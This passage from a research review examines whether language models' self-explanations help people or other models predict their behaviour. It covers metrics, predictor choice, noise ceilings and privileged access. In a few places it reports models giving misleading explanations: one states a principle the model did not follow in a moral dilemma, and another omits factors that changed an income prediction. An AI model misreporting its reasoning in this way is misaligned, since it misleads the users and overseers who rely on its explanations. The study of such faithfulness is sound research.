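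An experimenter therefore has to state an input distribution, and free text has no obvious one. Nguyen and colleagues use the reference model to generate the inputs. The model first answers the original input and explains its answer. The researchers then give it the explanation and instruct it to write alternative inputs that fit. Finally, the model answers each alternative under the original task instructions, and the researchers compare the new output distribution with the original one. They call the property they are measuring self-consistent sufficiency and the score SCSuff.

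This setting favours the model because it decides which inputs fit its own explanation, so an odd belief about the weight of a dollar bill should do less harm. The explanations still generally fell short. Their scores were only weakly related to the model's size, accuracy or output entropy. (*Sufficiency is Relative*, an earlier abstract of the work, reported no correlation.) When a more targeted test was possible, such as planting a hint and checking whether the explanation mentioned it, the two methods agreed.

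SCSuff doesn't measure how useful an explanation is to someone else. A model that swaps the names of its reasons might still score well, because it could know what it means by them and write suitable alternative inputs. It might also write near-copies of the original input, which would make almost any explanation look sufficient. A low score could mean only that the model is bad at writing inputs to a specification. SCSuff is a useful check on a model's consistency, but a poor replacement for testing predictions on inputs that users will meet.

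### Weak and strong predictors

A weak predictor may miss what an explanation implies, which makes the explanation look less useful than it is. It also makes avoidable errors without the explanation, which leaves more for the explanation to correct. Mayne and colleagues' figures show which effect was larger. The last column can be calculated from the accuracies.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | NSG |
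|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% |

The two strongest predictors gained less than half as much from the explanations as the others did. Dividing each gain by the predictor's room for improvement narrows the difference but does not remove it. Gemini 3 Flash without explanations was more accurate than Qwen3-32B with them, so a stronger predictor could achieve much of Qwen3-32B's gain without explanations. The comparison is approximate because the two strongest predictors made about 20,000 forecasts under each condition, while the others made about 122,000.

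Hong and Roth's StrategyQA experiment has the same pattern. Explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. The predictors first decided whether they could infer an answer, and on one kind of question the weaker one scored 40.5 percent without an explanation, which is worse than guessing. Some of the gain may therefore come from getting the predictor to guess more often. A score in bits would treat a refusal to guess as a prediction of even odds, with a penalty of 1 bit, instead of counting it as an error.

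Stronger predictors were also more accurate with the explanation, so the weaker ones left some information unused. None of the five predictors was the strongest model of its time, and Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger one might extract more information from the explanations or predict well with less help from them.

Rankings are more stable across predictors than the gains themselves. Mayne and colleagues compared how the five predictors ranked the 18 reference models by NSG and found agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement rose to 0.95 when they compared averages over different groups of four predictors, but any two such groups share three members, so they would agree fairly well anyway.

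A predictor may also favour explanations from models in its own family. Gemma-3-27B seemed to favour the Gemma models, while the two OpenAI predictors showed no such preference and Gemini 3 Flash gave the Gemini models relatively low scores. Using predictors from several developers reduces this problem.

### Can a language model stand in for a person?

Chen and colleagues compared predictors using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On StrategyQA, kappa was 0.50 between two people, 0.49 between a person and GPT-4, and 0.34 between a person and GPT-3.5. Agreement was lower on the task of choosing the better reply, at 0.27, 0.30 and 0.06 respectively. On both tasks, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but GPT-3.5 agreed with them much less, which makes it a poor substitute for a human predictor.

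A person and a language model may agree on what an explanation implies but gain different amounts from it. The language model may be better at guessing another model's answer without an explanation, since the two models learned from similar text, and the explanation would then help it less than it helps the person. To measure the gain for people directly, Hong and Roth ran a study with 50 GPT-4 answers and seven follow-up questions for each. Participants had to guess the answer of a "robot" rather than give their own, and to state their confidence and reasons. Explanations improved the accuracy of both people and language models.

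In their later paper, Hong and Roth tried another kind of predictor, a small model trained to imitate the reference model's answers, with or without its explanations as additional training material. They wanted to test whether explanations that help a reader also help a model trained on them. For step-by-step reasoning, the gains under the two methods were positively correlated across reference models. For fixed sentences listing the most influential parts of the input, the correlation was weak or negative. But each correlation covers only three reference models and two closely related scores, so this is weak evidence.

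The safest choice is the predictor that will use the explanations in practice. If loan officers will read them, the test should use loan officers or similar people, or at least check that the explanations improve a language model's predictions about as much as they improve loan officers' predictions. If an automated monitor will read them, the test should use that monitor.

### How many forecasts are enough?

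Suppose an explanation corrects 18 of 100 forecasts and makes 8 others wrong, for a gain of 10 points. If the forecasts are independent, the standard error is 5 points and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 20. At a baseline of 70 percent, the NSG could be anywhere from about 0 to 67 percent, before allowing for uncertainty about the baseline. With 1,000 forecasts, the interval for the gain narrows to about 7 to 13 points. Distinguishing two models whose gains differ by one point would take about 19,000 forecasts for each, if the two were tested on different inputs.

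Forecasts are rarely independent. All 100 in the loan test rely on one explanation, so they may measure the value of that sentence fairly well but reveal little about the model's other explanations. If a test has *m* forecasts per explanation and their results have a correlation of *r*, the number of forecasts should be divided by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

With ten forecasts per explanation and a correlation of 0.2 between forecasts for the same explanation, 1,000 forecasts give about as much information as 357 independent ones. Testing more explanations is therefore usually better than testing each one on more inputs.

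Mayne and colleagues' inputs overlap, because one record can be a close neighbour of several others. If the reference model gives an unusual answer for that record, several forecasts can be wrong as a result. Five predictors' forecasts for one pair are not five independent cases either, since all five may misread the same sentence. To allow for this dependence, an experimenter can calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole groups of related forecasts instead of single forecasts.

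The estimate also depends on how confident the reference model is in the sampled answers. Mayne and colleagues asked the reference models to state their confidence in each answer. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points when confidence was high, 10.2 when it was medium and 4.5 when it was low. Correctness does not explain this pattern, since high-confidence answers matched the true outcome 57 percent of the time and low-confidence answers 68 percent. The pattern held for all the proprietary models but not consistently for the smaller open ones. A sample with few low-confidence answers may therefore overstate how much explanations help predict such answers.

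NSG is based on accuracy, so it doesn't measure how confident the predictor is. To get a result in bits, an experimenter needs probabilities from the predictor. The cases used to calibrate those probabilities should have different explanations and records from the test cases, or the calibration will benefit from the same overlap.

### When the model disagrees with itself

If the loan model approves a particular applicant in 90 percent of runs, no predictor can have an expected accuracy above 90 percent on that application. The best strategy is to always forecast the model's most common answer. The noise ceiling is the accuracy of this strategy averaged over all test inputs. Substituting it for *A*₁ in the formula gives the highest NSG any explanation could reach.

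Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by having them answer every counterfactual question many times. The third row follows from their other figures.

| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanation | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy with explanation | 81.4% | 81.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 93.6% | 97.4% |
| Measured NSG | 35.6% | 34.9% |
| Highest possible NSG | 77.8% | 91.0% |

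Noise accounts for about a third of the remaining errors for Qwen3-32B and about a seventh for Gemma-3-27B, so most of the errors have other causes. The two models' NSGs are almost equal, but Qwen3-32B reached 46 percent of its maximum possible NSG and Gemma-3-27B only 38 percent. A comparison that ignores these maximums penalises the less consistent model for its randomness as well as its explanations.

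The ceiling assumes a predictor who knows the most common answer to every input. An accurate explanation of a single run may not convey that much, since the original answer may have been unusual. If the model approves an applicant in one run out of ten and the experimenter records that run, the model will be explaining a decision it rarely makes. Repeating the original question as well as the counterfactual would reveal such cases.

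Repeating an identical prompt also doesn't show how spacing, capital letters and punctuation affect the answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that tests of faithfulness seldom measure this sensitivity separately. Mayne and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B three versions of their instructions, describing it as a general assistant, a professional or a specialist. NSG ranged only from 26 to 30 percent, which is reassuring, but individual answers may still have changed.

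A faithful explanation of a random choice should state that the choice was random. GPT-5.2 gave such an explanation in one dilemma where both outcomes killed and spared equal numbers of people, writing that it had picked one arbitrarily. NSG gives no credit for this, because the predictor must still choose an answer and will often be wrong. If predictions were scored in bits, the predictor could assign equal probability to both answers and avoid the large penalty for a confident mistake. The best possible score would then be the entropy of the model's answers, which the experimenter could estimate from the same repeated runs.

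### When there is no single answer to forecast

All of this is easiest when the model answers yes or no. For short answers taken from a passage, Hong and Roth counted how often the predictor's text matched the model's exactly and measured how many words the two shared. Llama-3-8B's step-by-step reasoning increased exact matches by 24 points when GPT-5 mini was the predictor, but by 18 points when DeepSeek-R1 was. Exact matching doesn't work for a summary or a letter, because the same content can be written in many ways.

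In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask the predictor for a set of possible outputs instead of a single one. They break an explanation into small units, such as "mention the key event" and "include quotes". If a new article contains all of these elements, the predictor predicts that each will appear in the summary, and precision is the share that do.

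For GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries, human annotators found a precision of 0.81 for reasoning before the answer and 0.89 for explanations after it. For medical suggestions, the figures were 0.51 and 0.59. The medical test was harder to carry out. GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57 percent of the medical explanations into units, compared with 96 percent of the news explanations, and only 52 of 90 new medical questions contained everything the explanation required. Limpijankit and colleagues attribute the low medical scores to the model's behaviour rather than to the test, because precision rose to 1.00 when they gave the model its earlier explanation to follow.

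Precision has no baseline here either. Almost any news summary mentions the key event, so a predictor would expect that without reading the explanation. Precision also ignores anything in the output that the explanation doesn't cover, so a vague explanation can score very well. For instance, "the letter will address the applicant's request" would be right every time, but a reader still wouldn't know whether the bank grants the loan.

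Chen and colleagues suggest a contrastive test, in which the predictor picks the model's real output from a group that includes fakes. This restores a baseline, because the predictor can choose with and without the explanation. It also limits how much information an explanation can provide, to at most 3 bits when there is one real output among eight.

The result would depend heavily on how the fakes are chosen. Chen and colleagues propose using fakes that conflict with the explanation. If the explanation is that named people and places matter, the fakes would name no people or places. But a predictor could then find the real summary by looking for names, even if every summary the model writes contains them. Taking the fakes from other models given the same input would avoid this, because the explanation would then have to identify something particular to the reference model.

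Another option is to predict one attribute of the output, such as whether the letter grants the loan. The test is then a yes-or-no question again, so NSG, bits and the noise ceiling all apply. It measures only what the explanation reveals about that attribute, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand which attributes matter.

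## Do the self-explanations of current models help anyone predict them?

An early test found that models' self-explanations did not help predict their behaviour. Mills and colleagues built the test, ALMANACS (Anticipating Language Model Answers in Non-objective And Complex Scenarios), in 2023. Its questions are "non-objective" in that they have no correct answer. If they had one and the reference model usually found it, a predictor could forecast well just by answering the questions itself.

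ALMANACS covers 12 topics, including hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and harmful requests. Each topic has 15 templates, which are short scenarios with five gaps and 15 possible phrases for each gap. GPT-4 wrote several hundred templates per topic, and the researchers kept the ones where the model's behaviour was hardest to extrapolate. Every template yields 500 training questions and 50 test questions, and some phrases in the test questions never occur in training.

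The predictor, also GPT-4, estimates the probability that the model answers "Yes" to a test question. It first sees the ten most similar training questions and the model's answers to them, with or without an explanation of each answer. In the loan example, the predictor would see ten earlier decisions instead of one. It never sees an explanation for the test question itself, so leakage cannot help it.

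Mills and colleagues compared the forecasts with the model's probabilities in three ways. Besides the Kullback–Leibler divergence, they used the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no question is the gap between the model's probability of "Yes" and the predictor's forecast of it. If the model's probability is 0.9 and the forecast is 0.8, the distance is 0.1. The third measure, Spearman's rank correlation, compares only how the two sets of probabilities rank the questions, so a predictor whose forecasts are all 20 percentage points too low can still have a perfect correlation.

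The reference models were two small open models, Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) and Vicuna (7 billion). Flan-Alpaca's average divergence was 0.10 both with and without its own step-by-step explanations. Vicuna's was 0.08 without them and 0.10 with them. Almost all of that increase came from one topic, situational awareness, where the divergence rose from 0.12 to 0.27. Three other kinds of explanation did not reliably help either, and the other two measures gave similar results.

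To check whether GPT-4 was able to use explanations at all, the researchers built an artificial model that calculated its answers from five variables with a known formula. GPT-4's divergence fell from 0.54 without an explanation to 0.30 with a rough description of the formula and 0.16 with the exact weights. Ten people also made forecasts for 375 of the questions about Flan-Alpaca. Overall, no kind of explanation clearly helped them, although self-explanations did help with hiring decisions. Most likely, these two models' explanations added little to what ten examples of their behaviour had already shown.

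### Better results on tabular records

In 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 newer models, and the explanations of all 18 helped predict their answers. Five predictors forecast the models' answers on 7,000 pairs of inputs from seven datasets. Self-explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. They removed 11.0 to 36.5 percent of the predictors' errors, a share called the NSG. The table shows ten of the models.

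| Reference model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
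| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

In one successful case, GPT-5.2 predicted that an employee would soon leave the company and cited the employee's short time there as the main reason. The counterfactual employee had been there longer and had more education. With the explanation, all five predictors correctly forecast that GPT-5.2 would expect this employee to stay.

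How much the explanations helped depended heavily on the subject. Averaged over the models, NSG was 42.8 percent for predicting diabetes but only 6.0 percent for moral dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. On the dilemmas, explanations made predictions significantly worse for all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models, with an NSG of −30.4 percent for Gemma 3 12B.

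A separate test used questions about social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent. NSG was 9.4 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 percent for Gemma 3 27B. Explanations may be less useful for predicting answers to ethical and social questions, but two datasets are not enough to establish this. The researchers created the counterfactuals for these two datasets differently from those for the other datasets, which could explain some of the difference.

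Larger models did not consistently give more useful explanations. In the Qwen 3 family, NSG rose at every step from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, it doubled between 1 and 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had the highest score in the study. The proprietary models showed no clear trend. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8 percent, while the more powerful Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4 percent. Mayne and colleagues suggest that greater size helps only until a model reaches a modest level of ability.

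Raising the reasoning effort from none to high also made little difference to NSG, which increased slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and not measurably for GPT-5.2. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation written for the user helped the predictors more than the reasoning did. The reasoning was 5.4 times as long on average, so the predictors may have overlooked the relevant part.

### When every predictor is wrong

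Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors predict wrongly after reading it. The last column of the table shows how often this happened. If five predictors were each wrong 19 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong in only two or three cases out of 10,000. The actual rates are hundreds of times higher for most models, so the predictors were making the same mistakes.

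The count includes cases that all five predictors would also have got wrong without the explanation, for instance because the reference model gave an unusual answer. Subtracting these cases would give a better estimate of how often explanations make predictions worse.

In some cases, the explanation does seem to be at fault. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 made the car swerve, again killing the men. A reader who believed the explanation would have expected the model to let the car continue both times. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

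The wider data mostly don't suggest, as this example does, that models conceal their use of sensitive characteristics. In the income dataset, explanations were about equally likely to mislead all five predictors whether or not the counterfactual changed the person's race, sex or age. Changes in education or occupation raised the risk. In the breast cancer dataset, the risk was 83 percent higher when the counterfactual changed whether the patient had received radiotherapy. The explanations seem to have been worse at describing how the models used task-relevant information than at revealing bias. In one of the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed an income prediction when race and marital status changed, although its explanation had mentioned neither.

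### People gained more confidence than accuracy

The predictors in that study were all language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers forecast GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more correct forecasts out of 700. If the forecasts were independent, this gain would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 60 of them had changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The volunteers' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This is worrying because people who become more confident without becoming more accurate will make more serious mistakes.

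The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question, and did little when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not discussed. Persuasive details sometimes misled volunteers. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how an explanation can turn a correct forecast into a wrong one.

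The language models in the same study gained far more, but partly because explanations made them decline fewer cases, and declining counted as an error. If a coin toss had decided every case they declined, the average gains would have fallen from about 31 to 15 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 15 to 8 for GPT-4.1.

These gains are still larger than the volunteers' gain of 2 points. On the questions both answered, the language models' forecasts matched the volunteers' only about 60 percent of the time, and chance would give 50 percent. A gain for a language model is therefore weak evidence that people will benefit as much.

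Explanations also made these language models less likely to forecast GPT-4's original answer, especially when that answer was factually wrong. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, predictors expected too many changes and explanations made them expect fewer. So the benefit cannot come only from explanations making predictors stick to the original answer.

### Summaries, medical advice and unusual behaviour

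Explanations of longer outputs are harder to test. Limpijankit and colleagues compared explanations of news summaries with explanations of answers to health questions from a Taiwanese medical website. People evaluated GPT-4 Turbo's explanations, and in a larger automatic evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo judged those of three other models. The scores measure precision, the share of the details implied by an explanation that appear in the model's output for a new input.

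| Model | News, reasoning before the answer | News, explanation after | Medical, reasoning before the answer | Medical, explanation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

For all three models, reasoning before the answer was more precise for news, and explanations after the answer were more precise for medical advice. In the human evaluation of GPT-4 Turbo, explanations after the answer had done better on both tasks. Each score is based on only 24 to 48 explanations, so these differences may not mean much.

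The difference between the two tasks is more consistent. Limpijankit and colleagues think medical advice is harder to forecast because small details can change it completely. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but if the question also mentions a high-caffeine supplement, it might tell them to stop taking it. An explanation of the first answer would not help a reader predict the second.

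The medical explanations also applied to a narrower range of questions, with generality scores of about 0.2 compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for news. This is at least partly because the researchers told the models to keep the news explanations abstract and to base the medical ones on the details of the question. Neither evaluation had a baseline without explanations.

*Would this change your answer?* does have such a baseline for open-ended prompts, in cases where a model behaved unusually or made a mistake. Five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation with or without the model's explanation, then predicted whether particular claims would be true of the model's output after a change to the prompt. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did not improve the predictions. Training the models to explain themselves better did not consistently change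 this.

### Asking a model what would change its answer

A model can also predict its own behaviour. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked models how an input would have to change for them to give the opposite answer. A good reply is valid, meaning that the model does give the opposite answer when it receives the changed input in a new conversation, and minimal, meaning that no smaller change would have been enough.

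Suppose the loan model refuses an applicant who earns 24,000 and would approve the same applicant only at 30,000 or more. The only explanation that is both valid and minimal is "I would have approved an income of 30,000." "I would have approved an income of 200,000" is also valid, but it leaves the reader guessing about every income between 24,000 and 200,000. "I would have approved an income of 25,000" is a smaller change, but it is invalid and would mislead the reader.

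To find the minimal change, an experimenter has to know the model's answer to every possible input. The researchers therefore used three artificial datasets with between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs each. In one, the model used a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to judge whether it cost more than $1.5 million. Seven models answered every input, so the researchers knew exactly where each model's decisions changed.

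When the models were not asked for a minimal change, the changes they proposed were usually valid but much too large. OpenAI's o3 gave valid changes every time, but on the three datasets they overshot the minimal change by an average of 16, 42 and 50 percent of the greatest distance between any two inputs in the dataset. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it named the largest house in the dataset 46 percent of the time. Averaged over all models and datasets, only 2.9 percent of the proposed changes were minimal.

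When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models tended to make changes that were too small. On the income dataset, the share of valid changes fell from 97 to 36 percent. The models found the minimal change 14.9 percent of the time on average, and no model found it more than 32 percent of the time on any dataset. The more capable models had no clear advantage.

The researchers found that inconsistent decisions did not explain the failures, at least for Llama 3.3 70B. When they reworded the income task in 50 ways, 91.4 percent of the model's invalid changes remained invalid under every wording. Difficulty measuring the size of a change could not explain the strongest models' failures either, since o3 picked the closest of four inputs every time in a separate test.

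A more likely cause is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of its reasoning, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 never considered how it would answer the changed input, and it often treated the decision as another model's. When the researchers told it to predict its own answers, the share of valid changes rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent. They point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation.

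*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a more encouraging trend. Larger models were more likely to propose changes that reversed their own answers, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, and the changed inputs stayed close in meaning to the originals. This is consistent with the 2025 results, where most changes were valid if the question did not mention minimality. A changed text can be close in meaning to the original and still differ from it more than necessary, so the newer results do not show that large models can identify where their decisions change.

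### Why the results differ

Differences between the models explain only part of the disagreement. Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna were weak models, and weak models also gave the least useful explanations in the tests on tabular records. But two of the studies tested Qwen3-8B, and its explanations raised accuracy by 8.1 points on tabular records (an NSG of 29.2 percent) while not helping at all on open-ended prompts. Since the model was the same, this difference must come from the tests.

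One difference is that six of the seven datasets used by Mayne and colleagues have 8 to 13 named entries per record, and a counterfactual changes at most two of them. An explanation that names the decisive entries is then easy to apply. An open-ended prompt has no such list, and the output may depend on a phrase that the model's explanation leaves out and the predictor overlooks.

The studies also chose their cases differently. ALMANACS kept the scenarios in which behaviour was hardest to extrapolate, and *Would this change your answer?* concentrated on mistakes and odd behaviour, while the tabular records were mostly ordinary cases. The positive results may therefore overstate how much explanations help in the cases where people most need them.

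Whether explanations help also depends on how much the predictor already knows. In ALMANACS, the predictor had ten of the model's answers to similar questions, and in the tests on tabular records it had one. With ten answers, a capable predictor can infer much of what it would have learned from an explanation. We can't tell how large this effect is from these studies, because they also differ in many other ways. An experimenter could measure it by giving predictors the same explanations with one, three or ten earlier answers.

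The newest proprietary models whose explanations these studies tested are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer, but the studies used it only as a predictor. NSG did not rise consistently with ability among the proprietary models, so these results are a poor basis for guessing how useful newer models' explanations are.

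## Does a model reveal more about itself than an outsider could work out?

A loan officer who has never worked with the bank's model could read the refused application and guess that the income was too low. That guess would help a predictor as much as the same explanation from the model. An explanation can therefore improve predictions without showing that the model has special knowledge of itself, because the explanation may contain only what any sensible reader of the application would have suggested.

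Philosophers call this special knowledge of oneself privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know that you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your expression or what you tell them. A language model would have privileged access if its reports drew on information that an observer could not get from its inputs and outputs. A correct report is not enough to show this. For instance, a model may correctly report its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, but a different model can infer the temperature equally well from the same prompt and text.

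### Swapping in another model's explanation

Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access by replacing self-explanations with explanations of the same answer from other model families. If a model's explanation contains only what an outsider could have written, the swap should make no difference. The swap preserved 88 to 95 percent of the gain. The table shows NSG averaged over the top three models in each family.

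| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation | Advantage in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

Self-explanations did better in every family, but they led to only about 5 to 12 more correct forecasts per 1,000. The advantage was largest for breast cancer records (4.6 points of NSG) and smallest for moral dilemmas (0.9 points).

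It is unclear which predictors made these forecasts. In their main text, Mayne and colleagues exclude predictors from the families of both the model being explained and the model that wrote the explanation, but their formula excludes only the second family. Under the formula, the weakest predictor, Qwen3-32B, would forecast the Qwen models only from other families' explanations, which would exaggerate the advantage of Qwen's own explanations. The strongest predictor, Gemini 3 Flash, would forecast the Gemini models in the same way, which would understate the advantage of Gemini's own. Since both families show an advantage, the choice of predictors probably does not explain the whole result.

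The advantage doesn't seem to come only from the reasoning that most of these models write before they answer, which a model can draw on when it explains itself but an outsider never sees. The Gemma 3 models write no such reasoning, and their own explanations still did better. In a separate test that swapped explanations between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both models kept an advantage with reasoning switched off (3.4 and 8.9 points).

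The Gemma result is weak evidence, though. It is the smallest of the five, and it shrinks to 0.8 points if the average includes all four Gemma models. Mayne and colleagues also randomised whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first. When the explanation came first, it could have acted as reasoning for the answer, even in a model that has no separate reasoning trace.

In an online summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues also mention the possibility that models learned about themselves during training. Training on long tasks may reward a model for knowing its own tendencies and abilities, because this helps it plan. That would be real self-knowledge, but the model could have it without any access to how it reached the particular decision it is explaining.

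Style may contribute as well. Explanations of the same answer can differ in how certain they sound, which may itself help the predictor.

Each model may also simply give the reasons it finds most convincing, and the same considerations may drive its decisions. For the employee whom GPT-5.2 expected to leave because of a short time at the company, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer but cited the low salary, junior position, age and education. All five predictors made the correct forecast for the longer-serving, better-educated employee when they had GPT-5.2's own explanation, but all five got it wrong with Claude's.

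GPT-5.2 may have had access to the fact that it had relied on the employee's time at the company. But it could also have explained its decision as it would have explained someone else's, by naming the factor it generally rates as most important. A closely related model would probably have named the same factor. For comparison, Mayne and colleagues used only explanations from models in other families, so their results are consistent with both possibilities.

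### Can a model predict itself better than a trained rival can?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the results on privileged access as mixed. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found evidence for it by training two models to predict the same model. They asked about a property of an answer that the model had not yet given, such as the second letter of what it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

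Before training, models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common reply. Binder and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own answers, and GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama's answers. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o. More training data did not close the gap.

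The self-predictions also adapted when the model's behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its answers to other prompts too. GPT-4o was not trained to predict its new answers. Where its answer had changed, its self-predictions matched the new answer 35.4 percent of the time and the old one 21.7 percent of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then identify the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, such as predicting the main character's name in a story they would write. In the test closest to explaining a decision, the model had to predict whether it would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama had no advantage in predicting itself. It was correct 74.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o's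 predictions of Llama were correct 76.5 percent of the time.

### A model is most similar to itself

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can merely because the two models differ. GPT-4o and Llama, for example, learned from different data and behave differently. If each tends to predict what it would do itself, each will predict its own behaviour better than the other can, even without privileged access to itself. A fair comparison needs a second model that is almost identical to the first.

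Song and colleagues made such comparisons with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. They first measured which of two similar sentences a model considers more likely:

Δ = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2).

The researchers then asked the model which of the two sentences was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its replies should match those probabilities more closely than they match a near-identical model's.

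On sentence pairs where the models disagreed, the correlation between replies and probabilities was never above 0.25, even within a single model. A model's replies predicted a near-identical model's probabilities about as well as its own. Once Song and colleagues accounted for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's replies had no advantage in predicting its own probabilities. A second experiment, in which the models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result.

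These models had no training in self-prediction, so the result does not directly contradict Binder and colleagues. It also concerns knowledge of language, and a model might have access to its reasons for refusing a loan but not to the probabilities it assigns to sentences. But the objection applies to the swap experiment too. An experimenter could address it by swapping in explanations from a near-identical copy of the reference model. If these helped predictors just as much, the reference model's explanations would still be useful, but their advantage would come from similarity.

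Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) included close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B in one of the three tests in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They took features from inside Llama-3.1-8B, gave each one to a model as part of its input, and trained the model to describe which texts activate the feature. Another language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 for similarity to reference descriptions.

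| Model that describes Llama-3.1-8B's features | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with its internal activity aligned to the smaller model's beforehand | 74.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without this alignment | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that privileged access improves explanations. But the predecessor and the instruction-trained version did as well as the model itself, as we would expect from Song and colleagues' objection. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that how well one model can explain another depends on how similar their internal activity is. This similarity may be what allows a model to read the feature at all.

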